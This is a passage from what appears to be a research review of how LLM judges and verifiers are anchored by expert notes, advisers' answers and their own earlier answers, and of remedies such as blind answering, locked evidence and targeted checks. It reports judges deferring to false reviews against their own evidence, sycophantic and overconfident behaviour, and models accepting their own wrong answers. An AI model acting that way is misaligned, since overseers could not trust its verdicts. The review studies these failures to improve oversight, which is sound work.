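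Opus 4.7 had 287 harmful flips and 150 helpful ones. Suppose that a note's errors are unrelated to the judge's, and that a note that agrees with the judge changes nothing. If the note is right with probability q, it produces 150q helpful flips and 287(1 − q) harmful ones. The two are equal when

q = 287 / (287 + 150) ≈ 0.66.

Notes that were right more than 66 per cent of the time would therefore have raised Opus 4.7's accuracy. The last column of the table gives this break-even point for each judge.

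| Judge | Accuracy without note | Accuracy when the note contradicts every verdict | Note accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 62.3% | 66% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 75.1% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 67.8% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 62.8% | 62% |

An expert who had really reviewed the work would probably be right more often than that. With notes that were right 80 per cent of the time, Opus 4.7's accuracy would rise from 76 to about 83 per cent. So the harmful flip rates alone can't show that the judges trusted experts too much. Cases such as the migration are better evidence, because the judge's own checks had already answered the question.

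The judges also, sensibly, gave more weight to a note when its source was more credible or its wording more certain. In a separate test, Sonnet 4.6 saw a failed trajectory and marked which of seven or nine kinds of error it contained. It was then told in a note that all of them were present. Sonnet 4.6 then marked 80 per cent of the remaining kinds when the claim came from a domain expert, and 38 per cent when it came from another language model. When the claim came from an automated checker, the figure was 62 per cent with the word "definitely" and 22 per cent with "possibly". Even "possibly" made the judge report more errors, although it could inspect the work itself.

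### Remedies that also removed corrections

Brown and colleagues tried four remedies on Sonnet 4.6. The simplest was to tell the judge that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion from the evidence.

| Remedy | Harmful flips | Helpful flips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line instruction not to defer | 5% | 12% |
| Cite evidence for each requirement | 16% | 19% |
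| Guidance drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Second check of "fail" verdicts | 16% | 29% |

The one-line instruction worked best against harmful flips, removing 72 per cent of them, but it also removed 60 per cent of the helpful ones. Brown and colleagues emphasise that the remedies prevent more corrections than errors. For the instruction, this is true only in percentage points, because it removed a larger share of the harmful flips and the judge had about three times as many correct verdicts to protect as wrong ones to correct.

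Suppose 75 of 100 verdicts are right, 25 are wrong, and a note contradicts each one. Without the instruction, the note would introduce 13.5 errors and correct 7.5 existing ones. With the instruction, it would introduce about 4 and correct 3, so about five more verdicts would be right overall.

Notes from a real expert would sometimes agree with the judge. With notes like these, and under the same assumptions as before, the instruction helps if the notes are right less than about 68 per cent of the time and hurts if they are right more often. A team that trusts its reviewers might therefore do better without the instruction.

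The test probably overstates how well the instruction works, because the researchers wrote the instruction knowing that the prompt would contain a false review. The guidance drawn from past runs had a similar advantage, since it specifically ruled out treating an expert's earlier review as evidence. Less obvious hints, such as a scoring guide that focuses heavily on one kind of failure, might still bias a judge given either one.

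Newer models may also need less protection. Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, gave models without tools a misleading hint about questions they could answer. The hint overturned 25 per cent of Opus 4.7's correct answers, 17 per cent of Sonnet 4.6's and 12 per cent of the newer Opus 4.8's. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the newest Claude and GPT models, including Claude Opus 5.5, never acted on a user's false claim (for example, that a folder was empty) when the record contradicted it. These models might still defer to a false review, because an expert's verdict on a whole task is harder to disprove than a user's mistake about a folder.

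### Teaching the judge to weigh the note, or leaving it out

Brown and colleagues argue that a judge should learn to check an earlier verdict rather than work without it. Their panel attributed about a third of the helpful flips to better investigation. In one case, a judge had to check whether a film was on a director's published list of favourites, but the website blocked access. Without a note, the judge assumed the film was listed. With a note that the work was incomplete, it found an archived copy of the page, which did not list the film. A judge that accepts a note only when its own evidence supports the note would still make corrections like this one and would avoid the reversal in the migration.

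Sun and colleagues offer some evidence that training can teach this. They trained two models to prefer correct answers to wrong ones when the prompt contained a misleading hint, a correct hint, irrelevant text or nothing extra. For Qwen3-4B, harmful flips fell from 35 to 16 per cent, while accuracy with correct hints stayed at 98 per cent. Training Llama-3.2-3B only on misleading hints worked much worse. The model learned to reject correct hints too, and its accuracy with them fell from 79 to 56 per cent. Both models were small and answered questions without tools, so the method might not work as well for a judge that inspects databases.

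A fixed rule could also limit over-trust. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), language models run the checks, and an ordinary program combines the recorded results into a verdict. Such a program would have passed the migration, because all the checks succeeded. But a note could still influence a model's reading of one requirement, as with the huqin.

If the judge does not need the note, leaving it out is simpler than training the judge or carefully wording a warning, and it prevents the note from causing any harmful flips. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a similar result for models that look for security flaws in code, where separating the code from comments the model couldn't verify worked better than telling the model to distrust them.

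A team could leave out the expert's verdict and still give the judge a useful warning by telling it which points to check. In the test with lists of errors, notes that asserted the errors led Sonnet 4.6 to mark 46 to 65 per cent of the remaining ones, while notes that asked it to check for them had an effect of only 22 to 24 per cent.

A verdict hidden from the judge can still influence the judgment if someone who saw it chose the evidence. Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Makes the Decision?*, studied a system that looks for illegal Bitcoin transactions. One language model gathered evidence on each transaction, and another judged the transaction. Both could see a risk score from an earlier program.

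When the researchers hid the score from the judge but not from the investigator, features of the evidence, such as the number of searches and tool errors, still helped to predict whether a legal transaction had a high or low score. A judge based on Qwen2.5-14B still flagged 72 per cent of legal transactions with high scores and 37 per cent of those with low ones. Some of that difference may reflect real features of the transactions, since the score was derived from them.

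A tool-using judge that gathers its own evidence avoids much of this problem. But it still reads the agent's trajectory, which may include the agent's claim to have finished the task. That claim is also a proposed answer, so even the runs without the expert's note were not always fully blind.

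## Language models that answer before seeing the proposal

A developer can make a language model's answer strictly blind by sending a separate request that contains the task but not the proposed answer. Nothing from other requests carries over unless the software includes it. The developer can also use a single conversation in which the model answers first and receives the proposal in a later message. The first answer is still blind if no earlier message revealed the proposal, but the final verdict isn't, because the model has seen both answers by then.

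Some prompts contain the proposal and tell the model to solve the problem itself first. The model processes the whole prompt before it writes its first word, so it is not blind to the proposal, which can influence the solution that is supposed to test it.

Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, used separate calls to check altered maths problems. One model changed a condition in each problem and worked out the new answer. Two other models then solved the altered problem, and saw the original, the intended method and the proposed answer only in a later call. The researchers rejected the problem if either model's answer differed from the proposed one or if either had less than 60 per cent confidence in its own answer.

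### A first answer shown or hidden

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, studied how language models respond to advice they receive after answering. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. A second message said that another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50 and 100 per cent, had also answered. That answer was the same as Gemma's, the other latitude, or withheld. The message also showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx". The researchers invented the adviser, so they could pair any advice with any stated accuracy, and they ran 2,000 questions through all 36 combinations.

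Displaying the model's first answer gives the assess-first order. Hiding it comes close to the disclosure-first order, because the model answers again seeing the advice but not its first answer. Across all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer 32.5 per cent of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1 per cent when it was displayed. The table covers only opposing advice and compares the confidence the models kept in their first answer with the confidence Bayes' rule supports.

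| Model | Changed, first answer hidden | Changed, first answer shown | Confidence, hidden | Confidence, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85% | 39% | 30 points too low | 9 points too high |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74% | 39% | 34 points too low | 1 point too high |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 84% | 31 points too low | 25 points too low |
| o1-preview | 82% | 36% | Not available | Not available |

The averages imply that even without advice, Gemma 3 12B changed about 12 per cent of its answers when they were hidden from it. It changed none when it could see them. Keeping an answer without new information is reasonable, but the model's confidence also ended up 21 points too high, although it had learned only its own earlier choice.

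Under Bayes' rule, if a model is 80 per cent sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees, the model's confidence should drop to about 63 per cent and it should keep its answer. It should switch only when the adviser's accuracy exceeds its initial confidence. Gemma switched far too readily when its first answer was hidden.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Should switch below a confidence of | Switched more often than not below |
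|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The adviser with 50 per cent accuracy is the clearest case. The message described that accuracy as random chance, so following the advice is as much an error as following the wheel of fortune.

Overall, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule supports, while supporting advice moved it only 1.095 times as far. GPT-4o's figures were similar, at 2.44 and 1.08. Displaying Gemma's first answer made it less likely to change that answer, which offset much of its oversensitivity to disagreement. Doing the same for GPT-4o had little effect, so a developer can't rely on the two errors cancelling. All of these models are old, and the errors may balance differently in newer ones.

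The experiment can't show which order gives more accurate answers, because opposing advice was right only when the model's first answer was wrong, regardless of the accuracy stated in the message.

The tendency to keep a visible answer seems to depend on whose answer it is said to be. When the message attributed the first answer to another model of similar size, Gemma changed it 33.2 per cent of the time if it was visible and 31.3 per cent if it was hidden. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) similarly reports that six open models gave their own answers up to 26 per cent more confidence than identical answers from a user. Presenting a model's answer as the user's made the model's confidence in it more accurate. In a review, however, that label could lead to sycophancy, so it may be safer to present the blind answer and the proposal without naming the source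 of either.

Asking the model how sure it is would also be a risky way to settle a disagreement. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that a model's stated confidence mostly tracks how ready it is to commit to an answer, whereas the probabilities it assigns to its answers track whether they are right.

### Solving first, then grading

A grader can fail to spot a wrong answer even when it can answer the question correctly. In *Do Before You Judge*, 11 models graded the work of three weaker ones. On average, each grader overstated the share of correct answers by 11 to 22 percentage points. On MMLU Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only about 60 out of 100 when grading wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly themselves.

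Giving the grader its own earlier answer as a reference helps it use what it knows. On MMLU Pro, this improved grading once the grader could answer more than half of the questions unaided, though the threshold will vary from task to task. The grading prompt also told the grader to start by solving the question independently, but that prompt already contained both its earlier answer and the one under review, so only the earlier answer was written without seeing the one under review.

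*MathMistake Checker* (2025) describes a tool that checks a student's work one step at a time. The model reads the earlier steps, predicts the next one before seeing it, and then compares its prediction with what the student wrote. This suits long solutions, where two correct methods may diverge early. However, the model has still read the student's earlier steps and may continue from a mistake in them.

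### Writing down the evidence before the verdict

A judge that has to see potentially biasing material could first commit to a record of the evidence. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, call their version of this Proof-Before-Preference. To compare two summaries of a document, the judge writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, supporting each with a quotation or reference. The protocol then locks the notes. The judge scores the summaries from these notes alone, and the scores determine the verdict.

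The researchers tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as judges of summaries. They labelled each summary as the work of a language model or an older kind of program, first with the labels swapped and then with the true ones. After seeing the true labels, judges that had given a direct verdict changed it in 76 to 85 per cent of cases. Judges using the protocol, which locks their notes on four qualities, did so in 5 to 22 per cent. Judges that reasoned about the same qualities without locking their notes changed their verdicts in 76 to 82 per cent of cases, about as often as those that gave a direct verdict.

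These figures measure stability rather than accuracy. Tapwal and colleagues did not check the verdicts against human ones or measure the extra cost. Part of the stability follows from the rules, because a judge that can't add to its notes has little room to revise its verdict, even after a valid correction. The judge's prompt also included the labels while it wrote its notes, so the evidence wasn't blind. A label that names the author is also a weaker test of anchoring than a proposed verdict.

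Locking evidence before a verdict can make the verdict worse. In *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (Singh, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 chose the better of two answers in 1,500 comparisons, giving 24,000 judgments across all conditions. With a lock, one call recorded the evidence without picking a winner, and another chose from that record without seeing the original answers. A stricter version assessed each answer in its own call before a third call compared the two records. The table shows how often the judges agreed with human preferences.

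| Procedure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Average output per judgment (Sonnet 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 75.3% | 75.8% | 1,279 tokens |
| Evidence and verdict in one call | 76.0% | 75.6% | 1,864 tokens |
| Locked evidence | 71.7% | 70.0% | 4,183 tokens |
| Each answer assessed separately | 67.3% | 69.2% | 6,825 tokens |

Locked evidence took more than three times as much text as a direct comparison and lowered agreement for both models. Compared with writing the evidence and the verdict in one call, it also made the verdicts 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to change when Singh swapped the order of the answers. The most likely reason is that the model couldn't go back to the answers during the final call to fill gaps in the notes, although the procedure also differed in other ways. A blind review should therefore hide the proposed verdict but keep the work available.

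### Errors that two blind reviewers share

Hiding a proposal stops it from causing errors, but a reviewer can still make the same error independently. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verification Mirage* with six models that answer questions about medical images. When the models checked their own answers in a fresh call, they accepted 71 per cent of the wrong ones. The models then answered the questions again without seeing their earlier answers. In 79 per cent of the cases where the first answer was wrong, the new one repeated the error or was compatible with it.

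The models also accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors, even though the prompt didn't say which model had made them. After adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing its errors were, the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. Whatever led a model to give a wrong answer probably also leads it to accept that answer.

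Using a different model helps only if it makes different mistakes. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that checking improves results less when the solver and checker produce similar solutions, and that models gain little from checking themselves. Two models with similar training can therefore agree on a wrong answer, as happened with the nine LLM judges whose votes were worth only about two independent ones.

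Judges given the same reference answer can also make the same error if that answer is flawed. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), giving 11 open models a reference answer raised their average pairwise agreement from 76.6 to 81.4 per cent. Combining verdicts based on five references instead of one raised accuracy only from 81.4 to 82.3 per cent.

### Passing agreements and checking disagreements

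A blind answer is most useful for deciding which proposals need a closer look. The system accepts a proposal that matches the blind answer, and if the two differ, it sends both to a further check.

The invented reviewer from the start worked blind on 100 proposals, 20 of them wrong. The reviewer's answers matched 72 of the 80 right proposals and 4 of the 20 wrong ones. The other 24 proposals would go to a further check, which in this example reaches the right decision 90 per cent of the time. The table compares this reviewer with one that repeats 79 per cent of the wrong proposals, the rate at which Jin and colleagues' models repeated their own errors.

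| Wrong proposals repeated | Accepted without a check | Share of those that are right | Sent to a check | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76 | 95% | 24 | 6.4 |
| 79% | 87.8 | 82% | 12.2 | 17.0 |

Without review, there would be 20 errors. The second reviewer removes only three of them, and its agreement adds little evidence that a proposal is right, since 80 per cent were right before review. A team could easily mistake the reviewer's low rate of disagreement for a sign that the proposals are good. It can find out whether they are by checking a random sample of the agreements.

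Agrawal and colleagues tested a similar system on maths and science problems. A small model solved each problem four times. If all four answers matched, the system accepted that answer without further computing. Otherwise, a stronger model was given the different answers to compare, but not the number of times each had appeared. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with taking the most common answer, and the extra computing as a share of that used for the four attempts.

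| Problems | Stronger checker | Small model checks itself | Extra computing with the stronger checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | +5.0 points | −3.3 points | 44% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | +5.9 points | −2.3 points | 83% |
| JEEBench (engineering entrance exam) | +3.5 points | −2.2 points | 100% |

Over 2,918 problems, the stronger checker corrected 148 wrong answers and made 4 right ones wrong. It had to follow a set form, listing each solution's assumptions and comparing them with the problem. The same model did better by 0.6, 3.7 and 9.2 points when it reasoned freely, so the gain came from the stronger checker, not the form.

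They also give a rule for when a check should overturn the favoured answer. The checker's approval of the rival answer has to be convincing enough to outweigh the favourite's head start:

probability of approval if the rival is right / probability of approval if it is wrong > odds that the favourite is right / odds that the rival is right.

Suppose that when a proposal and a blind answer disagree, the proposal is right 60 per cent of the time, the blind answer 30 per cent, and neither 10 per cent. The odds of being right are then 1.5 for the proposal and about 0.43 for the blind answer, so the checker must be at least 3.5 times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one. Small models checking their own work fell short of the required ratio because they approved too many of their solutions, about ten times as many as the stronger checker did.

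A check should also look for a specific inconsistency, such as a wrong sum or a broken condition, rather than just produce a third answer. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) recommends this and says to keep the answer if there is no inconsistency. It warns that a checker that just writes another fluent solution can overturn a correct answer.

Jin and colleagues use the disagreement between two answers to decide what to check. If one answer places a shadow in the left lung and the other in the right, the check only has to establish which lung it is in. A fresh model call examines the image with that question but sees neither answer, and the system records the finding before comparing it with the two answers. This guards against the kind of over-trust shown by the judge that verified a database migration and then deferred to the expert's note. The method reduced acceptance of wrong answers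 by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best method that had the model judge without seeing the candidate, and it also improved overall at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The benefit still depends on how many accepted answers are wrong. In an earlier trial, the check withdrew 23.9 per cent of the wrong answers that a model had accepted, but also 12.1 per cent of the right ones. At those rates, the check would do more good than harm only if more than about a third of the accepted answers were wrong, assuming both kinds of mistake matter equally.

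Some tasks are too hard for a blind answer to be much use. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models attempted difficult open-ended maths problems and then checked their own solutions. They were better at judging whether a step was correct than at producing correct steps. A reviewer that can't find a proof alone may still find the flaw in one it has read.
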